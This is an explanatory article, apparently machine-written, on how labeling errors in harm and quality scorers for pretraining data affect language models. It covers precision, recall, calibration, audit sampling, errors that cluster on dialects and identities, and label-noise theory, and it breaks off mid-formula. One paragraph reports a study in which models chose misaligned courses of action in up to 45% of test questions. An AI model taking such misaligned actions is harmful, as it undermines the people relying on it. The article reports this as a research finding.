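# How labeling errors in document scores affect pretrained language models

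## Document scores, their uses in pretraining, and the errors they contain

A language model acquires most of its knowledge during pretraining. A neural network goes through a very large body of text, the corpus, and at each position assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. Training adjusts the network to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Over the whole corpus, this means maximizing Σ log π(x), where π(x) is the probability that the model gives to document x. The sum gives every document the same weight regardless of its content, so the model learns to imitate insults, scams and broken code as readily as encyclopedia articles.

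Most pretraining text comes from the web, and there is too much of it for people to read. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) gives the size of Common Crawl, the public web archive behind many corpora, as around 250 billion pages. Developers therefore use a program, called a scorer, to assign a number, called a document score, to each document or part of a document. They use the score to decide how to treat the text in training.

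Developers usually score documents for harm and quality. They score for quality because much of the web is junk that wastes computing time. One reason to score for harm this early is that later safety training is easily undone. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained a conventionally pretrained model to refuse harmful requests, then trained it on school math problems. The math training nearly quadrupled the share of harmful requests the model complied with.

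Other attributes can matter too. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) removed text about AI systems, including science fiction about evil machines. They used a blocklist, which flags any document containing a listed term, and it flagged 9.30% of their pretraining data. On questions that offered an AI assistant a well-behaved and a misaligned course of action, the model trained on the remaining text chose the misaligned one 31% of the time, compared with 45% for a model trained on everything. Much of the removed text would pass any ordinary harm or quality filter.

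### How developers score a whole corpus

Most pretraining still relies on simple rules that remove particular web addresses or explicit profanity, according to *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026). The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes automated filtering of sexual content and personal data for a new model and leaves detectors for individual harms to future work.

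The method that takes the most compute is to have a language model read every document. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) prompted Qwen 3 8B, a mid-sized open model, to rate every document in a training set from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe). Most of the scores discussed here come from an intermediate method, in which a strong model or a group of people labels a sample, a small scorer is trained to reproduce the labels, and the scorer then runs on the whole corpus.

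Maini and colleagues wrote a rubric with six levels, had a GPT-4 model label about 10,000 web texts with it, and trained a small classifier on the labeled texts. The classifier is an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers, with an added layer that turns those numbers into a score. They used it to score 600 billion tokens. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues later ran a released version over about 1.15 trillion tokens in 579 GPU-hours, compared with about 6,300 GPU-hours to pretrain their largest model.

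Scoring only the documents that a simple check flags reduces the computation further. To keep hazardous biology out of a model, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, checked every document for blocklisted terms and sent only documents with at least two to a classifier, which they had trained on 198,184 labeled documents. The whole filtering pipeline used less than 1% as much computation as training.

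Quality scoring follows the same pattern. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) starts from the similarity between a document and a set of benchmark questions, which takes too much compute to calculate for a full corpus. The paper therefore trains FastText, a fast text classifier, to tell the top tenth of documents from the rest, runs it on the full pool, and by default keeps the top 10% of tokens.

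Albalak and colleagues separate the function that computes a score from the mechanism that acts on it. The separation is useful for thinking about errors, because one and the same wrong score has different consequences under different mechanisms. There are four in common use:

- Filtering leaves rejected documents or tokens out of training. In the version that Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tested, a document drops out if the average score of its sentences falls below a cutoff, the score at which a document's treatment changes.
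- Sampling turns the score into a probability, so a document with a middling score still has some chance of entering the corpus. A related rule repeats high-scoring documents several times.
- Tagging keeps the text and puts a marker in front of it that states its score class, good or bad; training on such text is conditional training. At generation time the developer starts the prompt with the marker for "good", which steers the model toward text of that class.
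- Weighting multiplies a text's contribution to the training loss (the error that training reduces) by a function of its score, so that poorly scored text still counts, only for less. Korbak and colleagues used exp(R/β), where R is the score of a sentence or line, higher being better, and a smaller β makes the weight climb faster.

### Missed documents, false alarms and the example corpus

The literature on harm filters uses the terms "false positive" and "false negative". These terms are confusing for quality scorers, because the "positive" document may be the one the developer wants to keep. It is simpler to define errors by which documents the developer wants. A missed document is an unwanted document that the scorer accepts, such as a bomb recipe that passes a harm filter or a page of search-engine spam that passes a quality filter. A false alarm is a wanted document that the scorer rejects,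 such as a history of lynching that a harm filter drops or a good but oddly formatted physics page that a quality filter drops.

We can compute three rates from the counts. Recall is the share of unwanted documents that the scorer rejects. The false-alarm rate is the share of wanted documents that it rejects. Precision is the share of rejected documents that are unwanted. People often make the serious mistake of confusing the last two.

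The example corpus is an invented set of 1,000,000 documents, of which 20,000 (2%) are harmful. The scorer has a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, which most people would call good.

| | Rejected | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 18,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Harmless | 49,000 | 931,000 | 980,000 |
| Total | 67,000 | 933,000 | 1,000,000 |

The scorer misses 2,000 harmful documents and wrongly rejects 49,000 harmless ones. Of the 67,000 documents it rejects, 18,000 are harmful, so its precision is 27%. Filtering lowers the share of harmful documents from 2% in the raw corpus to 0.21% in the accepted set (2,000 of 933,000).

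Precision is low because harmful documents are rare, and a formula in terms of odds makes this plain:

harmful : harmless among rejected documents = (recall / false-alarm rate) × (harmful : harmless in the corpus)

The scorer contributes a factor of 0.90/0.05 = 18. The corpus contributes 1/49, since it holds 49 harmless documents for each harmful one. Their product, 18/49, gives odds of about 0.37 to 1, which is the same 27% precision. On a corpus that was half harmful, the same scorer would have a precision of 95%. Catching all 20,000 harmful documents at the same false-alarm rate would raise precision only to 29%. To reach 90% precision at the present recall, the developer would have to lower the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.2%.

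Overall accuracy is not a useful substitute. The scorer classifies 94.9% of the documents in the example corpus correctly, but a program that accepts every document would classify 98% correctly.

Minder and colleagues found this problem in real data. Their classifier put 4.7% of documents at level 3 or above, which they treated as harmful, and 1.0% at level 5, "severe". They then had a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, rate 975 of the "severe" documents again. It rated 2.7% of them severe and 61% benign; typical false alarms were domain-registration records, safety data sheets, spam and source code. The 2.7% understates the classifier's precision for harm in general, since a document that drops from 5 to 4 is still harmful by their cutoff. But because 61% were benign, that precision cannot exceed 39%. Precision for the "severe" class was low mainly because severe documents are rare. If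 nearly all of the 1.0% were false alarms for that class, the false-alarm rate was only about 1%, yet precision was still near 3%. The audit drew only on documents the classifier had flagged, so it doesn't show how many harmful documents the classifier missed.

Precision therefore depends on both the scorer and the corpus. O'Brien and colleagues report that their blocklist had 98% recall, with a precision of 58% on one test set and 44% on another. About 36% of the documents in the second test set were unwanted. No web corpus has a share close to that, so neither precision figure can be used to estimate the blocklist's precision on web data.

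When good documents are rare, the accepted set can also include many poor ones, which is the more common concern with quality scores. Suppose only 100,000 of a million documents are good, and the scorer again rejects 90% of the poor documents and 5% of the good ones. It accepts 95,000 good documents and 90,000 poor ones.

### Calibration, and errors that cluster

A score between 0 and 1 can be read as a probability only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the documents with a score of 0.7, for example, are unwanted. Ordinary training practice tends to break calibration. Because one class is much rarer than the other, developers rebalance the labeled sample. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* discarded documents from the larger class until the two were the same size. Maini and colleagues multiplied the loss on every text with a harm score above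 0 by a constant, 100 for their larger classifiers, because they cared most about recall.

Suppose a scorer is trained on a sample in which half the documents are harmful, and its scores are perfectly calibrated for that sample. A score of 0.9 then means the odds that a document is harmful are 9 to 1. In the example corpus, which has 49 harmless documents for each harmful one, the same score means odds of 9 to 49, or a probability of about 16%. The ranking of documents does not change, so a filter need not perform worse if the developer chooses a suitable cutoff. O'Brien and colleagues used a cutoff of 0.0105, which removed about 5% of the documents in the last part of pretraining. However, the inflated scores do affect a rule that samples or weights documents by the score itself.

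All these rates are averages, so they don't show where the errors fall. Random errors are unrelated to a document's content, while systematic errors cluster on certain topics, styles or groups. If the 49,000 false alarms in the example corpus are random, every harmless topic loses about 5% of its documents. If they all fall on one topic with 98,000 documents, that topic loses half of its documents, yet recall, precision and the false-alarm rate are the same in both cases.

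Real filters make clustered errors. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) audited four pretraining filters on web sentences that mention gender or regional origin. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, a widely used list of sexual vocabulary flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. A list of slurs flagged a slightly smaller share of the sentences mentioning transgender people (3.5% against 5.7%) because it contains no vocabulary aimed at them. The direction of a systematic error therefore depends on the scorer, and a developer cannot predict it from the attribute alone.

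### Where the errors come from

An error can enter through the labels, through the scorer, or through the choice of what to label.

Wrong labels in the training sample are the most direct source of errors in document scores, because a scorer that fits them perfectly will reproduce them across the corpus. Maini and colleagues tried several small language models as raters and found that the Llama models often gave a 4 or 5 to text that both GPT-4o-mini and human reviewers rated 0. One of them gave a 4 to an article about motorized sunglasses that lower a shade in bright light, citing "suggestion of self-harm and potential radiation exposure". Human labels are more consistent, but people also disagree. Stranisci and colleagues asked two annotators whether they would remove each of 500 sentences. The two agreed on 85%, but their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1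 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.46. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which automated systems disagreed, so agreement on ordinary web text is probably higher.

A scorer makes mistakes even when every label is right, typically on text unlike the labeled sample. O'Brien and colleagues started with a forget set of 24,453 biology papers that a model should not learn from and a retain set of 66,360 general biology papers that it should. The same facts can appear on the web in news stories, lecture transcripts or exam questions, and they warn that a classifier trained on papers may not recognize them there. They therefore had a language model rewrite papers in those other forms, and they added about 75,000 web documents labeled by another language model. The web documents probably help the scorer with unfamiliar text, but they also introduce the second model's labeling errors.

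Long documents are also prone to false positives. O'Brien and colleagues split them into chunks and reject the whole document if any chunk crosses the cutoff, so a book has many more chances of being wrongly rejected than a forum post does.

The remaining source of error is a label that measures something other than what matters for the model. Albalak and colleagues give the probability that a text comes from Wikipedia as an example of a score. A scorer could estimate this perfectly and still reject an excellent repair manual. The mismatch can be worse for harm scores. When Maini and colleagues trained a model only on text with a harm score of 0, the share of attacks that got a harmful answer rose from 38.8% to 43.8%, measured after further training on math problems. They suspect that a model that has never seen unsafe text does not learn how to respond to it. If they are right, perfect labels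 would not have helped.

Minder and colleagues relabeled a sample with a better judge. This method exposes wrong labels and scorer mistakes, but it doesn't show which of the two put a domain-registration record among the "severe" documents. If the judge applies the same definition of harm, relabeling also can't reveal a mismatch between the label and what the model needs. To find that mismatch, a developer has to train a model on the scored text and test how it behaves.

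## Measuring a scorer's errors on the corpus it will score

A scorer's accuracy on a balanced test set, one with as many harmful documents as harmless ones, is a poor guide to its errors on a corpus where harm is rare. Suppose two harm scorers both catch 90% of harmful documents, but one wrongly rejects 0.1% of harmless documents and the other 1%. Their accuracies on the balanced set are about 95% and 94.5%, so most people would treat them as equals. On the example corpus, they wrongly reject 980 and 9,800 harmless documents, which makes their precision 95% and 65%. If the test set holds 1,000 harmless documents, the only evidence of this difference is one wrong rejection by the first scorer and ten by the second.

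The harmless examples in a test set may also differ greatly from web text. Few people would think to include domain-registration records, which Minder and colleagues found among their false alarms. Measuring errors on the corpus itself is safer. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text from a corpus as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They chose the cutoff that gave the best F1 score (which combines precision and recall) on a held-out part of that corpus.

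### Drawing and weighting the sample

An audit needs human labels from both sides of the cutoff, because rejected documents alone can't give recall. The procedure is:

1. Score the corpus and split it at the cutoff into accepted and rejected documents.
2. Divide each side into bands by score. Draw documents at random within each band, and draw a larger share of the documents in the bands near the cutoff.
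3. Have people label the documents without seeing the scores.
4. Give each label a weight equal to the number of documents in its band divided by the number of labels in that band.
5. Add up the weighted labels to get recall, precision and the false-alarm rate, and compute an interval for each.

The simplest version has one band on each side. If people label 1,000 rejected and 1,000 accepted documents from the example corpus, they would typically find about 269 harmful documents among the rejected ones and 2 among the accepted ones. Each labeled document represents 67 documents if it was rejected and 933 if it was accepted, so the scorer caught an estimated 18,000 or so harmful documents and missed about 1,900, a recall of 91%. Without these weights, the estimated recall would be 269/271, or 99%.

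In the audit by Stranisci and colleagues, the two annotators would have kept 88.5% of the text that pretraining filters flagged, so by their judgment the filters' precision on the audit's sample was 11.5%. This figure does not estimate the filters' precision on the web, because the sample overrepresented disputed sentences and the paper describes no reweighting to correct for that.

### Estimating recall from a handful of missed documents

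Precision is much easier to estimate than recall. With 269 harmful documents among 1,000 rejected ones, the 95% interval for precision runs from about 24% to 30%. The recall estimate depends on the two missed documents in the sample. If the sample had contained one missed document, the estimate would be 95%, and with four it would be 83%.

About 12% of such samples would contain no missed documents. The recall estimate would then be 100%, but that would prove little. If a share p of accepted documents is harmful, the chance of finding none in n labels is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) and falls to 5% when np is about 3. Finding none therefore gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the missed share, a result known as the rule of three. For 1,000 labels the bound is 0.3%, or about 2,800 of the 933,000 accepted documents, so recall could still be as low as 87%.

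Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, studied the same problem in legal discovery, where lawyers search millions of documents for those relevant to a case. He warns that people who evaluate their own search have a perverse incentive to take small samples, since a small sample is less likely to turn up a missed document. He also tested several ways to compute a confidence interval for recall. The usual method assumes that estimates are normally distributed around the true value. In simulations modeled on legal searches, its nominal 95% intervals contained the true recall only 86% of the time. In one real evaluation, it gave an interval of 49% to 107%, which extends past the maximum possible recall of 100%.

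Webber recommends a Bayesian method instead. It starts from a weak prior for the number of relevant documents on each side of the cutoff, updates each prior with the labels, and simulates the range of recall. His 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. For 2 missed documents in 1,000 accepted ones, the method gives a recall between roughly 75% and 98%.

Adding labels improves the estimate slowly. To estimate the number of missed documents to within about 20%, the auditor has to find around 100 of them, which takes some 47,000 labels from the accepted side. Moving labels from the rejected side to the accepted side also helps. In Webber's simulations with 5,000 labels, taking 20% from the rejected side and 80% from the accepted side gave close to the narrowest recall interval across scorers of different quality, but made the precision estimate less exact.

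### What stratified sampling gains

Stratified sampling draws documents separately from each score band. It should help because, if a scorer ranks documents reasonably well, most of the harmful documents it misses will have scores near the cutoff.

Suppose 33,000 of the accepted documents in the example corpus score just below the cutoff, and 1,800 of the 2,000 missed documents are among them. The auditor labels 500 documents from this band and 500 from the other 900,000 accepted documents. The standard error of the estimated number of missed documents is then about 690, compared with about 1,360 for a simple random sample of 1,000 accepted documents. A simple random sample would need almost 4,000 labels to reach the same standard error.

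The gain from stratification depends on correctly guessing where the missed documents are. If only 1,000 of them are in the band near the cutoff, the standard error is 1,360, the same as without stratification.

If the guess is right, the 500 labels from the large band will usually include no missed documents. By the rule of three, this excludes only a missed share above 0.6%, or 5,400 documents, which is a worse guarantee than the 2,800 from a simple random sample. The standard error is indeed low, but the auditor can't confirm from this sample that the large band is nearly clean, so it is best to publish the result for each band as well as the total.

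Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) note in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* that the ideal split of labels between bands depends on the variance within each band, which is unknown before labeling. They instead allot labels in proportion to band size. Within each band, they use the model's scores to sample likely errors more often, then correct for this with weights. On images of handwritten digits, where the classifier was wrong 1% of the time, 100 labels gave a mean squared error about nine times lower than random sampling did. On a breast cancer dataset with 50 labels, it was only 1.65 times lower, and score-based sampling without bands did slightly worse than random sampling. They tested images and tables and measured overall error rates, so the gains may not carry over to recall on web text.

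Another way to search the large band is to run a different scorer over it. Webber notes that the overlaps between several searches form natural strata. Documents that one scorer accepts and another rejects are promising to check, because scorers often disagree. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) compared two toxicity classifiers used to clean the Pile and Dolma corpora. The Pile's classifier flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that Dolma's flagged. Because the second scorer also makes false alarms, the documents it flags are candidates for labeling and can't be used as a count of missed documents.

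### When the people checking disagree

So far, we have treated human labels as correct. Suppose instead that the checkers wrongly mark 0.5% of harmless documents as harmful, which would be an excellent error rate. Among 1,000 accepted documents, they would mark about five harmless ones as harmful, along with the two that really are. The estimated number of missed harmful documents would more than triple to about 6,700, and estimated recall would drop from 90% to 73%. The same mistakes would barely change estimated precision, because harmful documents are much more common among the rejected documents.

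Checkers can also make the opposite mistake and overlook harmful documents, which can be harder to notice. If they overlook 20% of the harmful documents on each side of the cutoff, the recall estimate doesn't change, because both counts shrink by the same factor. But the harmful documents a scorer misses are probably subtler than the ones it catches, so people may overlook them more often too, which would make the recall estimate too high.

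Collecting more labels of the same kind fixes neither problem. In *Assessor error in stratified evaluation*, Webber, Oard and colleagues (2010) propose having an authority verify a sample of the labels and using the results to estimate the checkers' error rates. In the case above, the auditor can have an expert review all seven accepted documents that checkers marked harmful, plus a random sample of those they marked harmless.

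The expert should not know who or what assigned each label. Grossman, in *Selected publications*, describes an archivist who had reviewed 401,960 emails. A later blind review suggested that a machine-assisted search could have matched his recall with better precision, so some of the machine's apparent errors may have been his. Language models can label far more documents than people can, but their labels also need checking. Merlo, Marchesin and colleagues (2026) propose stratified sampling to reduce the human work of checking them.

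Some disagreement comes from the definition of harm, so experts cannot resolve it by reading more carefully. In the audit by Stranisci and colleagues, annotators marked 41 sentences for removal because they presented sex workers as commodities, and 22 for keeping because removal would make sex workers less visible. One group included an advertisement for webcam performers, and the other included an advertisement for call girls. When a definition allows both judgments, the auditor should compute recall and precision under a strict reading and a lenient one. The difference between the two results may well exceed the sampling error.

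### Drawing and reading a calibration curve

The auditor can also use the labels to check whether a score works as a probability. The auditor sorts documents into bins by score, then plots each bin's average score on the horizontal axis and its weighted share of harmful documents on the vertical axis. If the scorer is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. The scores overstate the chance of harm where points fall below the diagonal and understate it where points fall above.

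The scorer described earlier, which was calibrated on a half-harmful sample, produces a curve far below the diagonal on the example corpus:

| Score | Share of harmful documents at that score in the example corpus |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2% |
| 0.90 | 16% |
| 0.98 | 50% |
| 0.999 | 95% |

The curve stays near zero for most of its length and rises steeply at the right edge. The developer can correct this shape by dividing the odds for every score by 49. If the points are still off the diagonal, the scorer has some other fault, which the audit labels can help to fix.

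The estimate for each bin needs a confidence interval. If people find 16 harmful documents among 100 in a bin, the true share could be anywhere from 10% to 24%. Nearly all documents have scores close to 0, so bins of equal width work badly. Narrow bins around the cutoff are more useful.

The low end of the curve is the hardest part to check, for the same reason that recall is hard to measure. To check that 0.02% of the documents with a score of 0.0002 are really harmful, people would have to label 15,000 of them to find about three. With a calibrated scorer, a developer could estimate the number of missed documents without further labeling by adding up the scores of all accepted documents, but that estimate depends mostly on the low end of the curve.

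A curve for the whole corpus can also hide opposite errors in different groups of documents. Suppose a bin with an average score of 0.3 holds equal numbers of medical pages, of which 10% are harmful, and forum posts, of which 50% are. Overall, 30% of the bin is harmful, so its point lies on the diagonal, but the scores are too high for the medical pages and too low for the forum posts.

### Finding errors that cluster

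To find systematic errors, the auditor splits the results by topic, dialect, length and source. The auditor can also compare each group's share of the rejected documents with its share of the corpus, which requires no labels. In the earlier case where all the false alarms in the example corpus fall on one topic, that topic makes up about a tenth of the corpus but at least 73% of the rejected documents.

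This comparison finds groups that a scorer rejects unusually often, but those groups might contain more harmful documents. The auditor needs human labels from a group to tell whether the rejections are errors. A few labels can be enough when the rejection rate is far above the share of harmful documents. For example, if a scorer rejects 20% of a group and labels show that at most 2% of the group is harmful, then it wrongly rejects at least 18% of the harmless documents.

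Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) did an early audit of this kind in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*. They studied C4, a corpus built from one snapshot of Common Crawl. C4's developers had removed every document containing a word from a list of "bad" words. Dodge and colleagues rebuilt the corpus without that step and examined what the list had removed. They grouped 100,000 removed documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others were about medicine, science, law or politics.

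They then used a model trained on 60 million tweets to assign each document to the variety of English it most resembled. The word list had removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. One likely reason is that the list includes a word that some Black speakers use among themselves without offense. The rates don't show how many of the removed documents were harmless, and a model trained on tweets may misjudge the dialect of a web page. Still, a nearly sevenfold difference would be a strong reason to label a sample from each dialect.

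The corpus sizes that Dodge and colleagues give also show that the list tended to remove longer documents. It removed about 30 million of 395 million documents (8%), but 42 billion of 198 billion tokens (21%). The removed documents therefore averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for those that stayed. One would expect this from a rule that rejects a document for a single listed word.

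In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) studied how a scorer's errors affect a model. They used four methods to reduce toxic output from GPT-2 medium, a small model by present standards. All four were based on the same set of human-labeled online comments. One trained the model further on comments labeled nontoxic. The other three used a classifier or a second model to steer or select the output.

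Perplexity is higher when a model predicts a text less well. On tweets that an automated toxicity scorer had passed as nontoxic, a steering method called PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 for White-aligned English and by 4.3 for tweets that mention minority identities. With another method, GeDi, stronger steering raised perplexity more. Perplexity on African American English was about three times as high as on White-aligned English before any steering, and almost 400 times as high at GeDi's strongest setting.

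Crowdworkers also compared continuations from the altered models with continuations from the original GPT-2, for 50 prompts in each dialect. They rated the altered models worse on African American English in topic, fluency and style.

Xu and colleagues blame the labels, because annotators often misjudge African American English as toxic and many toxic comments attack minorities. A scorer trained on these labels learns to associate both the dialect and the identity words with toxicity. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by repeating the experiment with corrected labels. They also didn't pretrain a model on a filtered corpus, so their results don't show what effect that would have.

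The tweets are another weakness. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) criticizes what appears to be the same set of paired tweets, because the instructions for rewriting them changed their formality and vocabulary as well as their dialect. An auditor who splits a sample by dialect should therefore compare texts of similar formality. *How AI Fails* (2025) sets out to compare 10,000 tweets in each of two dialects and keeps only tweets that a dialect model classified with more than 80% confidence. This gives cleaner groups but probably leaves out writers who mix the two dialects.

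Newer audits cover the scorers that developers have used since. Stranisci and Hardmeier ran seven filters on Common Crawl and counted the mentions of named people that each removed. Dolma's toxicity classifier removed 0.9% of the mentions of Western women and 0.3% of those of Western men. The two quality filters removed a larger share of the mentions of Western men than of Western women. One of them, which favored text similar to popular Reddit links, removed 45% of the mentions of men and 33% of those of women. Some of the gap in the harm filters is probably intended, because the occupation they removed most often among Western women was pornographic actor. The audit has no human labels for separating the intended removals from false alarms.

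Quality scores need to be split in the same way as harm scores. *SLAyiNG* (2025), a dataset of queer slang, includes a test of why language models handle such slang poorly. Across slang terms, Dolma's quality scores correlated significantly with how well a model with about a billion parameters predicted the text, but its toxicity scores did not. An auditor who split only the toxicity scores would have missed this. The paper suggests that the quality filter may be the cause, but the result is only a correlation, and text that scores high on quality may just be easier to predict.

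Splitting the results by source can also show whether a few websites account for a high flag rate. The 2026 audit by Stranisci and colleagues examined sentences that at least one filter had flagged. Of those mentioning Central Americans, the list of sexual vocabulary flagged 99.3% and Dolma's classifier flagged 8.1%. A rate as high as 99.3% could come from a few websites that repeat the same text. If so, the paper's intervals for these rates would be too narrow, because they treat each sentence as independent. An auditor can check by counting each website once, or by resampling whole websites when computing the interval.

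Splitting the sample into many groups also produces chance findings. With 50 topics and 95% intervals, two or three topics will look unusual even if the scorer treats all of them alike. Stranisci and colleagues adjusted their significance tests for this. The simplest protection is to label a fresh sample from each suspicious group before changing anything.

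## What research on noisy training labels predicts, and where the comparison fails

An audit shows a scorer's error rates and the topics where its errors cluster, but not how those errors will affect a language model. Machine learning researchers have long studied how well a classifier learns when some of its training labels are wrong. Their results apply directly to training the scorer but only partly to the language model, because a wrong label has a different role in pretraining.

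### Results from supervised learning

In supervised learning, a program learns to predict the label attached to each training input, so a wrong label pushes it toward a wrong answer. The easiest errors to analyze are class-conditional, meaning that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the input's true class.

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, worked out the theory for two classes, +1 and −1. Let ρ(+1) be the share of +1 examples with the wrong label, and ρ(−1) the share of −1 examples with the wrong label. The two rates must add up to less than 1. If η(x) is the true probability that input x belongs to class +1, the probability that x carries the label +1 is:

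η̃(x) = (1 − ρ(+1) − ρ(−1)) × η(x) + ρ(−1)

The noisy-label probability η̃ rises with the true probability η, so a classifier that learns the noisy labels perfectly still ranks inputs in the right order, and the noise shifts only the effective cutoff. Suppose raters mark 20% of harmful texts as harmless and 1% of harmless texts as harmful. A scorer that rejects texts more likely than not to be labeled "harmful" will then reject only those with a true probability of harm above 62% (0.49/0.79). The developer can fix this by lowering the scorer's cutoff.

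Natarajan and colleagues also give a way to correct the training loss. If ℓ(t, y) is the loss for prediction t and label y, the developer trains on this instead:

ℓ̃(t, y) = [(1 − ρ(−y)) × ℓ(t, y) − ρ(y) × ℓ(t, −y)] / (1 − ρ(+1) − ρ(−1))

The formula subtracts some of the loss that the opposite label would produce. The result equals the loss on the true label when averaged over the random errors, so the errors no longer bias training. They still make training less stable, because the formula's denominator shrinks as the error rates grow, which gives each label a larger effect. On an artificial dataset, the paper's methods classified more than 88% of examples correctly when 40% of the training labels were wrong.

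Even without a correction, neural networks can tolerate many random label errors. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) kept a fixed set of correctly labeled images and added copies with random labels. A network still recognized more than 90% of handwritten digits with 100 random labels for each correct one, and another classified more than 85% of small photographs correctly with 10 random labels for each correct one.

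This works because random labels spread over all ten classes, so the correct label is still the most common one for each kind of image. When Rolnick and colleagues steered the wrong labels toward a single class, accuracy stayed high until that class was about as common as the correct one. The network also needed more correct labels as the noise grew. To reach 90% accuracy on the digits, it needed about 2,000 correct labels when there were 10 noisy labels for each correct one, and 10,000 when there were 50. A harm scorer with two classes can tolerate fewer wrong labels because they all fall on the same wrong class, so the correct label is the most common only if fewer than half of the labels are wrong.

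A network can also memorize wrong labels. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced all the labels of a photograph dataset with random ones. Several networks fit the training labels perfectly or almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new photographs. When only some of the labels were randomized, the networks again fit all the training labels, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. This is compatible with the digit experiment, which kept the number of correct labels fixed, because here each random label replaced a correct one.

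The networks began to fit the random labels only after several passes over the data. A scorer that goes through a small labeled sample many times could therefore memorize its raters' mistakes.

None of this covers errors that depend on the individual input, which should do more harm. Suppose 500 of 10,000 training labels are wrong. If the errors are random, about 5% of the labels on any topic are wrong, and a scorer can learn the right answer from the other 95%. If all 500 instead fall among 600 harmless texts about sex education, 83% of the labels on that topic are wrong. The scorer will learn to reject sex education, and more labels from the same raters will only make it more confident. The corrected loss doesn't help either, because it uses one pair of error rates for all topics.

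One experiment seems to contradict this. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, fine-tuned a 770-million-parameter model on labels stating which of two outputs is better. They compared labels flipped at random with labels flipped more often when the two outputs were close in quality. At equal error rates, both kinds of error did similar harm. But in their setup, every pair was more likely to be labeled correctly than incorrectly, so no kind of text had mostly wrong labels, and the experiment did not test the sex-education case.

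Gao and colleagues also found that additional labeling errors do more harm when the error rate is already high. They measured the fine-tuned model's win rate, which is how often its output beat the original model's. Raising the error rate by ten percentage points lowered the win rate by less than ten points when the error rate was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%.

### The scorer between the labels and the model

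Errors reach the language model in two stages, first through the labels that train the scorer and then through the scores it gives the corpus. The supervised learning results apply directly to the first stage, because the scorer is trained to predict the labels. With enough labels, a scorer can average out its raters' random mistakes and become more accurate than they are.

Labeling errors that average out of the ranking still bias the scores. Suppose raters label a sample with the same 2% share of harmful documents as the example corpus, and they mislabel 10% of the harmful documents and 1% of the harmless ones. The formula for η̃ then gives 0.89η + 0.01, so even a plainly harmless document gets a score of 0.01. A developer who adds up the scores of the 933,000 accepted documents to estimate the number of missed harmful ones will get about 11,100 instead of 2,000. If an audit has measured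 the raters' error rates, the developer can correct each score by subtracting 0.01 and dividing the result by 0.89.

The scorer can't average out systematic errors, such as the dialect bias that Xu and colleagues attribute to the labels, because nothing in its training data contradicts them. *From Garbage to Gold* (2026), a theoretical paper about prediction from many noisy inputs, recommends focusing label cleaning on systematic errors for much the same reason. That seems right for scorers, although the paper doesn't test them.

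A trained scorer usually gives the same score to the same text every time, and similar scores to similar texts. Its mistakes in the corpus therefore depend on the text, whatever caused them. This makes class-conditional noise at best an approximation for the second stage, and developers should expect the scorer's errors to cluster somewhat even if the raters' mistakes were random.

### Filtering: the label decides whether the model sees a text

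A filter's label never enters the language model's loss. If a scorer misses a bomb recipe, the model trains on the recipe's words, each of which is a correct target for next-token prediction. If the scorer rejects a good history article, the model trains on one fewer article. Experiments that deliberately flip a filter's decisions can test parts of this comparison, and the next section covers them. The rest of this section is inference from the supervised results.

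Neural networks' tolerance of heavy random label noise doesn't extend to harmful documents that a filter misses. In the digit experiment, the network trained on many correct labels for the same kind of image, and these outnumbered any particular wrong label. A filter removes the 18,000 harmful documents it catches, so they can't counteract the 2,000 it misses. All 2,000 expose the model to harmful content, and the effect depends on how much it can learn from them.

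Random false alarms should do less damage, because web pages often repeat each other's content. If a filter removes a random 5% of the pages about a common disease, the other 95% will still cover nearly all of the same facts. Rare facts are less protected, since a fact that appears on only one page has a 5% chance of disappearing.

Whether errors cluster should matter at least as much here as it does in supervised learning. Suppose the 20,000 harmful documents divide evenly among 20 subjects. If the errors are random, about 100 documents on each subject get through the filter. If they cluster, all 1,000 documents on each of two subjects could get through while the filter removes every document on the other 18. Recall is 90% in both cases. Which is worse depends on how many documents a model needs to learn a dangerous skill, and label-noise theory can't predict that number.

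Memorization can also happen in pretraining, but the model memorizes the missed text rather than a wrong label. The image networks needed several passes over the data to fit random labels, so a missed page that appears once is probably less of a risk than one that appears on hundreds of websites.

We can translate the corrected loss exactly, and the result shows why it is hard to use. The developer would like to train on all wanted documents and no unwanted ones. Let r be the recall and f the false-alarm rate. The formula then gives these weights:

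- each accepted document: r / (r − f)
- each rejected document: −(1 − r) / (r − f)

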